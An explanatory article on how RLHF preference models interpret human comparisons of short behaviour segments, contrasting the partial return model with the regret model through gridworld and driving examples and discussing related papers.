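# Why human preferences between segments of behaviour depend on what comes before and after them, and how the regret model accounts for this

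## How an agent learns from comparisons of short segments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a computer program, called an agent, to do what people want when nobody can write down exactly what that is. People watch pairs of short recordings of the agent's behaviour and say which they prefer. An algorithm infers from their answers what they value, so that the agent can pursue it. For example, a backflip is hard to express as a formula over joint angles, but most people can recognise a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Chatbot developers have since adopted the same approach.

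The method can infer what a person values from their answers only if it has a preference model, which is a formula for the probability that a person will prefer one recording to another, given what that person values. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed one called the regret model and tested it with a small game about a delivery van.

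The game is played on a ten-by-ten grid. Each person first drives a yellow van around it for a while and learns how many dollars each event earns or costs. The person, called the labeller, then compares pairs of segments, which are short clips cut from a longer run of behaviour. Each segment here is three moves long. In one pair, the van in the left clip doubles back and then hits a sheep, while the van in the right clip runs into a roadblock. The labeller can answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell", and judges 40 or 50 pairs in total.

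### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, a state is the situation at a given moment, here the cell in which the van stands. An action is something the agent can do, here a move of one cell north, south, east or west. A transition is one step, made up of a state, an action and the state that results. A three-step segment therefore contains three actions and four states, including the one in which it ends.

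Each transition carries a reward, a number for how good or bad that step is. In the van game, the reward is +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. A move onto plain road earns −1 and a move onto brick earns −2. A coin in the cell adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. A van that drives at a house or the edge of the map stays where it is and receives the reward for the surface under it. If the left clip runs over plain road, its rewards are −1, −1 and −50. The reward function is the complete rule that assigns these numbers. Knox and colleagues wrote it and the labellers had learned it, but the learning algorithm had no access to it and had to recover it from the labellers' answers.

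An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment until then. Some researchers shrink later rewards with a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply a reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes. With γ = 0.9, the 50 for a delivery two moves away counts as 45, and with γ = 0, nothing counts beyond the next move. Changing γ can change which behaviour is best, so the discount factor is part of the goal. Knox and colleagues mostly set it to 1. They point out that people do not usually discount at a constant rate per step, so a fixed γ below 1 would be a doubtful guess about how a labeller discounts. The examples that follow also use γ = 1.

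In the van game, an action always has the same result, so the task is deterministic. In a stochastic task, chance affects the result, so we use the expected return, which is the average return over everything that might happen.

Episodes in the van game can also end early, when the van reaches the destination or hits a sheep, and there is no reward after that. A clip in which the van arrives on its second move can still count as three steps long, with an empty last step worth 0. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their robot tasks and games, because an episode that stops when the robot falls over reveals part of the task without any labeller's help. In the robot tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty.

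Three more quantities describe how good a position or a move is for an agent that plays perfectly from there on:

- The state value, V*(s), is the expected return from state s if the agent acts optimally.
- The action value, Q*(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It equals the expected value of the immediate reward plus γ times V* of the next state.
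- The optimal advantage, A*(s, a), is Q*(s, a) − V*(s). It is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other.

Suppose the van is on plain road with the destination two cells to the east. There is more plain road to the west, a house to the north and a sheep to the south. The best plan is to drive east twice, which earns −1 and then +50, so V* is 49. The four possible moves compare as follows.

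| Move | Reward now | V* afterwards | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, towards the destination | −1 | 50 | 49 | 0 |
| North, into the house | −1 | 49 | 48 | −1 |
| West, away from the destination | −1 | 48 | 47 | −2 |
| South, into the sheep | −50 | 0 | −50 | −99 |

Moving east, north or west brings the same immediate reward. These moves differ only in where they leave the van, and Q* and A* reflect that difference.

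When a move's outcome is uncertain, Q* averages over the possible outcomes. If ice made the eastward move succeed nine times in ten and otherwise sent the van into the sheep, Q* for that move would be 0.9 × 49 + 0.1 × (−50) = 39.1. A clip of the move would show either the van arriving safely in the next cell or the collision, but not this average.

### Why labellers see segments

Watching whole episodes demands too much attention from a labeller, though it would remove the difficulty of interpreting fragments. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives the example of autonomous driving, where a person would have to compare journeys that last for hours. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses short segments of fixed length because people do not give reliable preferences over long stretches of behaviour.

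Short clips also yield more answers from the same footage. Assmus and colleagues observe that a choice between two recordings carries very little information, however long the recordings are. Ten minutes of footage can be cut into one pair of five-minute clips, which gives one answer, or three hundred pairs of one-second clips, which give three hundred. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, which their contractors took three to five seconds to compare on average. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier experiments on whole trajectories, using less than ten times the human time.

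Clips can be too short as well. Christiano and colleagues found that with single frames, they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results in their robot tasks. A longer clip helped more than a shorter one, though less per frame. With very short clips, labellers spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. They still suspected that short clips of the arcade game Qbert confused people, and their agent never got past the game's first level with human feedback. In a small test of their own algorithm, Assmus and colleagues also found that it did worse with very short or very long segments.

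A short clip doesn't show the labeller what happens before or after it. Suppose a clip shows three moves over plain road and ends one cell short of the destination. Its rewards are −1, −1 and −1, and it leaves out the +50 that the van is about to receive. Three moves over plain road in a far corner of the map have the same rewards. Some tasks consist almost entirely of such stretches. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), assigns 1 to a win in chess, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position, so every reward in a clip from the middle of a game is 0, however well or badly the player moves.

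A segment also leaves out what happened before it. A labeller who sees a van start next to a sheep cannot know whether foolish driving put it there or the episode simply began in that cell. The two segments in a pair also usually start in different places, so a labeller who prefers one may like how the van drove or just where it was. Some earlier methods compared only segments with the same starting state, but that requires resetting the agent to a chosen state, which Assmus and colleagues note is impossible in some environments. Christiano and colleagues did not require a common starting state, and acknowledged that this makes the answers harder to interpret.

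Labellers can fill in part of what a clip leaves out. In the van game, they had already driven on the same map, so they had some idea of how far the van was from its destination at the start and end of each clip. The clips alone don't show whether labellers use that knowledge when they choose, so this has to be tested.

### From choices to a reward function

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes the standard procedure as a loop. The algorithm collects comparisons of the agent's recent behaviour, fits a reward function to them, trains the agent to maximise the fitted reward, and then collects comparisons of the new behaviour. The repetition matters because when Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points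 but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

The middle step, fitting the reward function, is where the preference model comes in. It starts from a guess at the reward function, often a neural network with adjustable parameters. From the guess the algorithm computes a score f for each segment. It then turns the two scores into a predicted choice:

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(f(1) − f(2)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

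If the scores are equal, the difference is 0 and the prediction is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. Doubling all the scores doubles the difference, which describes a labeller who has the same tastes but chooses more consistently.

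The rule is older than machine learning. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer. It follows that one can give every option a strength, a positive number, such that people choose it in proportion to its share of the total strength. Roger Shepard had used a similar rule in 1957 to model how people confuse one stimulus with another, and economists and psychologists now speak of the Luce–Shepard choice rule. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the version for paired comparisons in 1952. Scores can be negative and strengths cannot, so the strength of a segment is taken to be e raised to the power of its score, and a line of algebra gives the logistic form:

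e^f(1) / (e^f(1) + e^f(2)) = 1 / (1 + e^(f(2) − f(1))) = logistic(f(1) − f(2))

Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

People occasionally press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, but under this rule the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in scores grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. With that assumption, the model predicts that the labeller will choose the better-scoring segment 93% of the time when the difference is 4, and never more than 95% of the time, however large the difference.

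To improve its guess the algorithm needs a measure of how badly the predictions fit the answers. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss. Write μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0 if the labeller chose segment 1, the reverse for segment 2, and one half each for "same". Knox and colleagues discard "can't tell". Then, summing over all the comparisons,

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 preferred to 2) + μ₂ log P(2 preferred to 1)]

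With natural logarithms, a 50% prediction gives a loss of 0.69 whichever segment the labeller picks. A 98.2% prediction gives a loss of 0.02 if the labeller agrees with it and 4.02 if not, so confident errors add heavily to the total. The algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters of the reward function to lower the total loss. It ends up with the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable.

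Suppose the first guess gives every move a reward of 0. Both van clips then score 0, and the loss is 0.69. The labeller picks the roadblock over the sheep, and the algorithm lowers the score of the sheep clip relative to the other. This single answer is not enough to identify which of the three moves in the sheep clip was the bad one. Taranovic and colleagues stress that when the score is a total over steps, many ways of dividing the total among the steps fit the same answer equally well. To narrow these down, the algorithm needs other comparisons in which the sheep and the doubling back appear in separate clips.

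The procedure does not specify how to compute f. In their main experiments, Knox and colleagues learn from preferences in several ways, which all minimise the loss above and differ only in how they calculate the probabilities. The choice of f matters because the algorithm uses f to infer rewards from labellers' answers. If labellers judge segments by one thing and the algorithm assumes another, it will infer rewards that they never had in mind. Van Roy warns that people often choose based on what they expect to happen later, as when a buyer compares two cars by how well each will age. So f might be the sum of the rewards inside the segment, the negative of the amount by which its actions fall short of optimal ones, or the sum plus whatever reward the labeller expects to follow.

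## The case for judging a segment by its summed reward

The simplest choice for f is the sum of the rewards inside the segment. Researchers call this sum the partial return, because it covers only part of an episode. The partial return model puts it into the logistic rule:

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(partial return of 1 − partial return of 2)

A van that crosses three cells of plain road has a partial return of −3, and a van that crosses two plain cells and one brick cell has a partial return of −4. The model predicts that labellers will choose the plain road 73% of the time. It makes the same prediction wherever the two vans end up.

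The order of events within a clip makes no difference either. Christiano and colleagues, who popularised the formula, note that leaving out a discount factor means assuming the labeller is indifferent to when things happen in the clip. They thought adding one would also be reasonable.

### What the 2017 study showed

Christiano and colleagues tested the model on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the true rewards from the agent. People answered 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. In parallel runs, a program replaced the people and always chose the clip with the higher sum of true rewards.

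With 700 comparisons, the agents did nearly as well on all the robot tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true rewards. On one task human answers were more useful than simulated ones, and on the others they were between half as useful and equally useful. The games were harder. Most of the agents learned a good deal and some matched ordinary reinforcement learning, but in Breakout and Space Invaders they fell short even with simulated answers. The researchers also taught a simulated cheetah to run on one leg with 800 comparisons, and a car in the racing game Enduro to keep level with the traffic with about 1,300.

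These results show that an agent can learn a lot from people's answers when the algorithm interprets them as judgements of summed reward, but not that people judge that way. In the games, human answers were often less useful than those of the simulated labeller, which followed the partial return model exactly. People may have departed from that model, but Christiano and colleagues gave other explanations for the difference: labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of work.

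Partial return is still the default model. Assmus and colleagues use a different one, but acknowledge that most of the literature assumes it and that it has worked well in practice. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes partial return as the common choice, and *PrefMoE* (2026) adopts it "following prior work". *PrefO2O* (2026) and *UBP2* (2026) use the same sum, and *UBP2* draws its segments from anywhere in a trajectory. None of these last four papers derives the formula from evidence about how people choose.

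Simulated labellers often follow the partial return model too. Brown and colleagues generate their preferences from the difference in reward between two segments. In experiments like this the model is correct by construction, so good results provide little evidence about whether it fits people.

### Why researchers keep using it

One reason to judge a segment by its summed reward is that the sum is easy to compute. A neural network assigns a number to each step, and the algorithm adds the numbers up. Learning from a labeller's answer is just as simple. If the model gave the labeller's choice a probability of P, the loss has a gradient of size 1 − P with respect to the reward of each step, which raises the rewards in the chosen segment and lowers those in the other. The gradient's size is 0.5 when P is 50% and 0.02 when P is 98%.

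Regret takes much more work to compute, because it depends on the best behaviour available, which in turn depends on the rewards the algorithm is still learning. Suppose the algorithm changes its estimate of the reward for hitting a roadblock from −1 to −10. To update a clip's partial return, it subtracts 9 for each roadblock the van hits. To update the clip's regret, it has to work out whether the best route from each cell in the clip has changed, even if the van hits no roadblock. It would have to solve a planning problem each time it revised its estimate.

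Knox and colleagues got around this in their small game by working out in advance what a set of driving strategies would lead to from each cell, then using the results to approximate the best achievable reward under each new guess at the reward function. This was still slower than adding up rewards, and the loss was so unstable during training that they kept the reward function from the pass with the lowest loss. They argue that the extra computation may be worth it if it reduces the number of human answers needed or produces a better reward function.

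The partial return model also requires less expertise from labellers. The regret model assumes that labellers can recognise optimal behaviour, which Knox and colleagues concede is less likely when they lack expertise. The contractors in the 2017 study had a description of one or two sentences for each task, and played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. Someone with so little experience can see that a ship has blown up, but probably doesn't know the best manoeuvre from every position. The instructions also suited the partial return model, since they told contractors to judge only what they saw happen in the clip.

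The third advantage is that the rewards still apply when the environment changes. If someone moves the destination to the other side of the map, a delivery is still worth 50 and a sheep −50, so the van can plan a new route from the same rewards. Knowing that east was the best move from a certain cell no longer helps. The regret model also produces a reward function, but *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) points out that it recovers the right one only if the labeller's beliefs about the environment are correct. Under the partial return model, those beliefs don't affect choices, so mistaken ones do no harm.

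That advantage depends on people ignoring what comes after the clip. Marklund and Van Roy doubt that they do, and give the example of a person who cares only about winning at chess. This person may often choose a clip in which the agent captures the opponent's queen, because the capture makes a win more likely. An algorithm that assumes partial return would treat the capture as something the person values for its own sake.

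### Rewards that anticipate what comes next

The 2017 study gives an early hint of this problem, though a weaker one than later authors have suggested. In the robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than agents that received the true rewards. This surprised Christiano and colleagues, who suggested that "perhaps" the learned rewards were easier to learn from, because the procedure gave positive rewards to any behaviour typically followed by high reward. Marklund and Van Roy cite this passage as a sign that people choose partly by the reward they anticipate.

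However, the 1,400 answers came from the simulated labeller, which added up the true rewards in each clip and ignored what would happen next. If the learned rewards did reflect later ones, the fitting must have caused it. Suppose one clip in the van game shows two moves over plain road followed by a delivery, and another shows three moves over plain road far from the destination. The labeller chooses the delivery, and the algorithm raises the reward of all three steps in that clip. If the learned reward can depend on the van's position, cells near the destination gain reward because they often appear in winning clips. Other comparisons can correct this error, but with a limited number of them some of it may remain, and it happens to guide the van towards its goal.

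The human answers about Enduro, a game in which the player has to overtake other cars, offer a little more evidence. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers did better than one that learned from the game's own score. The instructions told people to judge only what they saw in the clip, but they seem to have given credit for overtaking that had not happened yet.

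This was a single training run, though, and the labellers may just have liked seeing the car catch up. If so, catching up was part of their reward, and the partial return model described them correctly. Human answers also worked better than simulated ones on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, but there the researchers had told people to prefer robots that stood upright. To find out whether people look past the end of a clip, an experimenter needs to know what they value at each step, as in the van game.

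### Repairs that keep the sum

Even if people look ahead, a defender of partial return can try to stop this from affecting the comparison, for example by showing only pairs of clips that end in the same state. What the labeller expects to happen next is then the same for both clips, so it cancels out when the model subtracts one score from the other.

The starting states can still differ. Suppose one van starts three cells from the destination and drives straight there, while another starts next to it, moves away, comes back and then delivers. Both earn −1, −1 and +50, so the partial return model predicts a 50% split, although the second van wasted two moves. Requiring the same start as well would remove this difference, and when both clips also run to the end of an episode in a deterministic task, partial return and regret agree exactly. But such pairs are hard to find in footage of a robot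 that almost never returns to the same position. The requirement would also rule out useful questions, such as whether it is better to finish beside the destination or beside a sheep.

Another repair is to make every episode the same length, which addresses a different weakness of the partial return model. Adding a constant to every reward can change the best behaviour without changing the model's predicted preferences between clips of equal length. If each step in the van game earned 2 more, the scores of two three-step clips would both rise by 6, so the predicted choice would stay the same. But plain road would be worth +1 instead of −1, so the van would do best to keep driving and never deliver. When all episodes have the same length, the constant adds the same amount to the total for every plan, so the best plan stays the same.

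Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why fixed-length episodes are so common. The repair makes the learned rewards safer to use, but it doesn't change how a labeller judges a clip or give the model any information about what the van could have done before or after.

A more ambitious repair changes how the rewards add up. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, question two assumptions behind the plain sum: that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally. Some tasks need a memory of earlier steps, and people pay particular attention to striking moments. Their model therefore uses a weighted sum:

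score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

H is the number of steps in the segment. Each reward r can depend on all the steps up to that point in the segment, and each weight w can depend on the whole segment. A transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, learns both from the labellers' choices. If the rewards don't depend on earlier steps and all the weights are 1, the formula reduces to partial return. Christiano and colleagues' Atari rewards already depended on the last four frames.

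A reward with memory can express goals that the standard reward can't. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do double backflips, which requires keeping count of the rotations. An agent with the standard reward failed to learn this. They also compared the two models on existing recordings of robots, labelling the preferences themselves. The table gives average results. Scores for mazes and locomotion are on a scale where 100 is expert performance, and results for the robot arm are success rates in per cent.

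| Task | True reward | Partial return, human labels | Preference Transformer, human labels | Partial return, simulated labels | Preference Transformer, simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in mazes | 59 | 20 | 49 | 26 | 50 |
| Hopping and walking | 84 | 62 | 84 | 80 | 80 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 75 | 77 | 78 |

The gain is largest in the mazes, but it is about as large there with simulated labels, and the simulated labeller judged clips by summing their rewards. So a closer match to human judgement can't be the main explanation there. Kim and colleagues think that access to earlier steps helps the network learn a reward that guides the agent better. In hopping and walking, the gain appears only with human labels, which fits their view of how people judge. But most of this gain comes from one set of recordings, on which the partial return agents averaged 12 with a standard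 deviation of 30.

Even with memory and weights, the score depends only on steps inside the segment. Kim and colleagues found that human and simulated labellers often disagreed, partly because people noticed which way the ant was heading. They had instructed people to rank a clip lower if the ant was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the ant in the other clip. Direction matters mainly because it affects where the ant will be after the clip ends.

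The network can learn some of this from the clip. In the mazes, the learned reward rose as the ant approached the goal. But the formula has no separate term for what the labeller expects to happen later, so the learned reward has to depend on that expectation. If someone then moved the goal, the ant could keep heading for the old location. Kim and colleagues suggest combining their approach with the regret model, which accounts for what the agent could achieve from the states it passes through.

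## The case for judging a segment against optimal behaviour

The regret model gives the labeller's view of the future its own term, so the learned reward doesn't have to absorb it. It assumes that people judge a clip by how much expected reward the agent's decisions gave up, compared with the best decisions open to it. For a single move, this loss is V*(s) − Q*(s, a): the value of the state minus the value of the move the agent chose there. It is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. Knox and colleagues add up the losses over a segment of n moves:

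regret = [V*(s₀) − Q*(s₀, a₀)] + [V*(s₁) − Q*(s₁, a₁)] + … + [V*(sₙ₋₁) − Q*(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)]

A segment has zero regret only if every move in it is optimal, and otherwise its regret is positive. Since less regret is better, the score f is the negative of the regret, and the logistic rule becomes:

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

In a simple example, an agent moves along a straight road with a goal at one end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and there are no other rewards. The highest return the agent can get from a cell d moves from the goal is −d, so V* = −d for that cell.

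An agent 5 moves from the goal has a V* of −5. If it steps back to 6, it receives −1 for that move and at best −6 for the rest of the route, so Q* for the move is −7 and the regret is 2. One point is for the wasted move and the other is for the move needed to undo it. A second step back, from 6 to 7, adds another 2. If the agent had moved from 5 to 3 instead, both moves would have been optimal and the regret would be 0.

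The table compares these two segments with a third, in which the agent starts right next to the goal and drives away from it.

| Distance from goal, start → end | Partial return | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 3 | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 → 7 | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |
| 1 → 3 | −2 | −1 | −3 | 4 |

All three segments have the same partial return, so the partial return model predicts a 50% split for every pair. The regret model predicts labellers will choose 5 → 3 over either of the others about 98% of the time. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) give an example with the same partial returns but regrets of 0 and 4, and suspect that readers will agree with the regret model. This is an appeal to intuition, though most people would probably share that intuition.

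### Why only the start and the end matter

When an action always has the same result, Q* is simply the reward for the move plus the value of the next state. The regret of a two-move segment is then:

regret = [V*(s₀) − r₀ − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − r₁ − V*(s₂)]

The value of the middle state, V*(s₁), appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. A third move would add V*(s₂) − r₂ − V*(s₃), and V*(s₂) would cancel in the same way. However long the segment is, only the first and last values survive:

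regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

In his slides for the talk *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox describes the bracket as the best possible return from the start state, given the segment. Regret is therefore the best return the agent could have achieved from the start of the segment, minus the best total it can still achieve once it has made the segment's moves. For the segment from 5 to 7, this is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The agent could have reached the goal in 5 moves and now needs at least 9 in total.

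The first formula scores each decision separately and the second compares situations, but they give the same number in a deterministic task. The second is easier to explain. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to calculate regret using the second formula with its sign reversed, which they call the change in expected return. When chance affects the results, the two formulas can give different numbers, and Knox and colleagues then use the first.

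The values of the intermediate states still cancel with a discount factor γ. If each move's regret counts γ times as much as the previous move's, the total regret over n moves is V*(start) minus the discounted partial return minus γⁿV*(end).

### What "before" and "after" mean in the formula

What came before the clip affects regret only by determining the state in which the clip starts. V*(start) is the best expected return attainable from that state.

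What comes after a segment affects its regret only through V*(end), the best the agent can still achieve from where the segment ends. The segments 5 → 3 and 5 → 7 have the same start and the same partial return, so the whole difference in regret comes from where they end. The segments 5 → 3 and 1 → 3 have the same end, so the whole difference comes from where they start. Both agents finish 3 moves from the goal, but the first moved closer to it, while the second moved away when it was almost certain to arrive.

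Using V*(end) means the regret model assumes optimal behaviour after the segment, even if the agent is half-trained and likely to drive the wrong way. A labeller who has watched the agent fail many times may expect worse. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) changes this part of the definition. It still compares the agent with the best policy, but calculates the value of the agent's action assuming the agent will continue the behaviour that produced the segment.

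Suppose an agent moves from distance 5 to distance 4 and would then take 8 more moves to cover the rest. Under the original definition, the move has zero regret. Under the revised definition, ignoring a penalty the researchers add for straying from a reference model, its regret is −5 − (−1 − 8) = 4. The change makes sense if labellers imagine what this particular agent will do next, but the score then no longer measures only the quality of the move they saw.

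### The yardstick is the best behaviour available

The regret model compares each clip separately with optimal behaviour from the states in that clip, then compares the two shortfalls. The segments 5 → 7 and 1 → 3 are both bad, each with a regret of 4, so the model predicts a 50% split between them. Neither regret would change if the labeller saw the clip next to a different one.

The argument for judging a segment against a standard outside the pair is that people judge behaviour by what the agent could have done instead. Kim and colleagues (2026) cite psychological research which found that people imagine how events will unfold and compare decisions with alternatives that did not happen. They argue that people judge unfinished reasoning the same way. Someone reading the first half of a proof, for example, asks where it is heading and whether there was a better way to begin.

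This research supports comparing a clip with some alternative, but not necessarily with the best one. A labeller might compare a van with an ordinary driver. If ordinary drivers usually waste two moves on a route, a van that wastes one would look good, although its regret is 1. The advantage of using the best behaviour is that every faultless clip gets the same top score, wherever it takes place. If labellers used an ordinary driver for comparison, a faultless clip would score higher on roads where drivers often make mistakes than on roads where they rarely do.

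### The car and the wall

Knox and colleagues illustrate their case with two clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall and the clip stops just before a bad crash. In the other, the car is already heading for a crash but escapes with a scrape. They give no numbers, so this example assumes a reward of −20 for a crash, −2 for a scrape and 0 for everything else.

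The first car starts on open road and could easily avoid a crash, so V*(start) is 0. Nothing bad happens during the clip, so its partial return is also 0. If the crash is unavoidable by the end, V*(end) is −20, and the regret is 0 − (0 − 20) = 20.

The second car starts where the best possible outcome is a scrape, so V*(start) is −2. It gets scraped, for a partial return of −2, and ends up safe, so V*(end) is 0. Its regret is −2 − (−2 + 0) = 0.

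The partial return model predicts that labellers will, 88% of the time, choose the car that is about to crash, because its clip contains nothing bad and the other clip contains a scrape. The regret model predicts that they will almost always choose the car that escapes. It is hard to believe that a person who understood both clips would choose the car that is about to crash.

A milder version shows the effect of the starting position more clearly. Suppose the first car can still limit the damage to a scrape when its clip ends. Its V*(end) is then −2 and its regret is 2, so the regret model predicts that 88% of choices will go to the second car. Each car now suffers one scrape if it drives well after the clip ends. The second car still has lower regret because a scrape was the best it could do from the start, whereas the first car started with a clear road and drove into a position where it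 could no longer avoid one.

The example assumes that the second car drove as well as it could. If it could have avoided the wall completely, its V*(start) would be 0 and its regret would be 2, the same as the first car's in the milder version. A labeller who can't tell whether the scrape was avoidable therefore can't be sure which clip has less regret.

### When the two models agree

Write ΔV for the change in state value over a segment, V*(end) − V*(start). In a deterministic task, the deterministic formula gives:

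regret of 2 − regret of 1 = (partial return of 1 − partial return of 2) + (ΔV of 1 − ΔV of 2)

The partial return model uses only the first bracket in the logistic rule, while the regret model uses both. The two models therefore make the same prediction whenever the second bracket is 0, which happens when both segments change V* by the same amount. For example, the segments 5 → 3 and 9 → 7 each raise V* by 2 and have a partial return of −2, so both models predict a 50% split.

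The models agree on clips that share a start and both run to the end of an episode, because the starting values are equal and both end values are 0. The end values can differ if the clips stop before the episode ends, and the starting values can differ if the clips have different starts.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated labellers that compare whole trajectories, because labels based on partial return over shorter segments don't match human judgements. The researchers accept that this makes it harder to work out which step led to the preference.

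The two models can also predict that labellers will prefer the same clip, but with different probabilities. If one clip is ahead by 1 on partial return and by 3 on change in value, the partial return model predicts that labellers will choose it 73% of the time, and the regret model predicts 98%. The models predict opposite preferences only when one clip is ahead on partial return and the other is ahead by more on change in value, as with the two cars.

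The predictions of the partial return and regret models differ most often in tasks where the reward is the same at every step until the end. Knox and colleagues list chess, go and football, along with any task where the aim is to reach a goal as quickly as possible. In these tasks, two segments of the same length that end before the task does have the same partial return, so the partial return model predicts that people will prefer each one half the time.

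Chess also shows that regret can miss distinctions that people care about. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and everything else 0, and the opponent plays perfectly. V* is then 1, 0 or −1 for every position, depending on whether best play leads to a win, a draw or a loss. A move that turns a win into a loss has a regret of 2. But in a position that is already won, capturing the queen has zero regret, and so does any quiet move that keeps the win. A labeller may prefer the capture just because they think it makes the win easier, which matters when players make mistakes, but V* is calculated as if this player won't make any.

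### What the model asks of labellers

The regret model keeps the logistic rule, so its predictions depend only on the difference between the two segments' regrets. It predicts a 98% preference for a segment with a regret of 0 over one with a regret of 4, and the same preference for a regret of 100 over a regret of 104. But a person who watches two disastrous clips may find it much harder to say which is slightly less disastrous.

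The assumption that labellers can recognise optimal behaviour is more demanding. Assmus and colleagues consider it the regret model's main assumption, because labellers must know or be able to estimate each action's advantage. Their own model uses a version of the action value, and they present it as a compromise between partial return and regret that avoids some of regret's assumptions. Labellers in their model still need some idea of what follows the segment.

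The assumption has a precedent in inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm infers a reward function from demonstrations. Researchers in that field often assume that the demonstrator acts optimally apart from random errors. Knox and colleagues' assumption is less demanding in one respect, since labellers only have to recognise good driving, not produce it. Even so, they designed the van game so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would be hard to work out from most cells, so their own assumption would sometimes fail.

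Labellers don't need exact values, because some errors cancel. Someone who thinks the goal on the straight road is ten cells further away than it is will underestimate V* by 10 at both the start and the end of a clip. The regret stays the same unless the clip reaches the goal. Other mistaken beliefs about how the world works distort the regret more.

Some evidence suggests that people find regret hard to calculate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge clips of the van game by either partial return or regret, then asked them to compare clips of a different game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth. Each group had ten people. Those who learned partial return made choices closer to that model than an untrained group did, but training in regret had no clear effect. The people trained in regret also reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. The researchers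 suspect that learning regret and then a new game tired them out.

The experiment was small, and it tested whether people could carry a calculation over to a new game. The regret model doesn't require anyone to do that calculation. People can see that a car is heading for a wall without assigning a value to its position. The result is more a reason for caution about training labellers to use regret than a reason to doubt that they already judge in a similar way.

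The model also assumes that labellers care about the quality of a decision even when luck decides the outcome, so they would prefer someone who sensibly declines a lottery ticket to someone who buys it and wins. This assumption is irrelevant in deterministic tasks.

### Faultless driving in a hopeless position

The regret model has the awkward implication that optimal behaviour in a hopeless situation scores higher than slightly flawed behaviour in a good one, because the model compares each agent only with what was possible from its own position.

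A van with sheep on all four sides has to hit one of them, so V* is −50. It hits one on its first move, so its regret is 0. Another van starts two cells from the destination, with a V* of 49. It bumps into a house, then drives straight to the destination and delivers. Its partial return is −1 − 1 + 50 = 48, so its regret is 1. The regret model predicts that labellers will choose the sheep collision over the delivery 73% of the time. The partial return model predicts that they will almost always choose the delivery, as surely most people would.

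The van experiment can't settle this case. On its map, the best plan from every cell led to the destination, so hitting a sheep was always a bad mistake. Knox and colleagues also removed the data of anyone who preferred a clip with a collision to one without, reasoning that they had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention.

A labeller's choice may depend on how the question is worded. In their first experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which shows better behavior?" and later changed this to "Which path do you prefer?" A labeller could choose the trapped van in answer to the first question, since its driver did nothing wrong. The second question sounds more like a choice between journeys, and nobody would want the one that ends in a collision.

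Labellers would give the algorithm more useful answers if they ignored the starting position. An agent in a bad position still has to decide what to do, and marking it down for being there gives the algorithm no information about which move was right. People may not actually judge segments this way, though.

The model would avoid the worst of the problem if it gave less weight to the value of the start. When Knox and colleagues fitted separate weights to the three parts of the formula, the value of the start counted for about half as much as the regret model assumes. With that weight halved, the trapped van would score −50 + 25 = −25 and the van that delivers would score 48 − 24.5 = 23.5, so the model would predict an overwhelming preference for the delivery.

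Showing only pairs that begin in the same state would also avoid the problem, because neither van would then have a better starting position. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume such pairs in their formal account.

### Other meanings of regret

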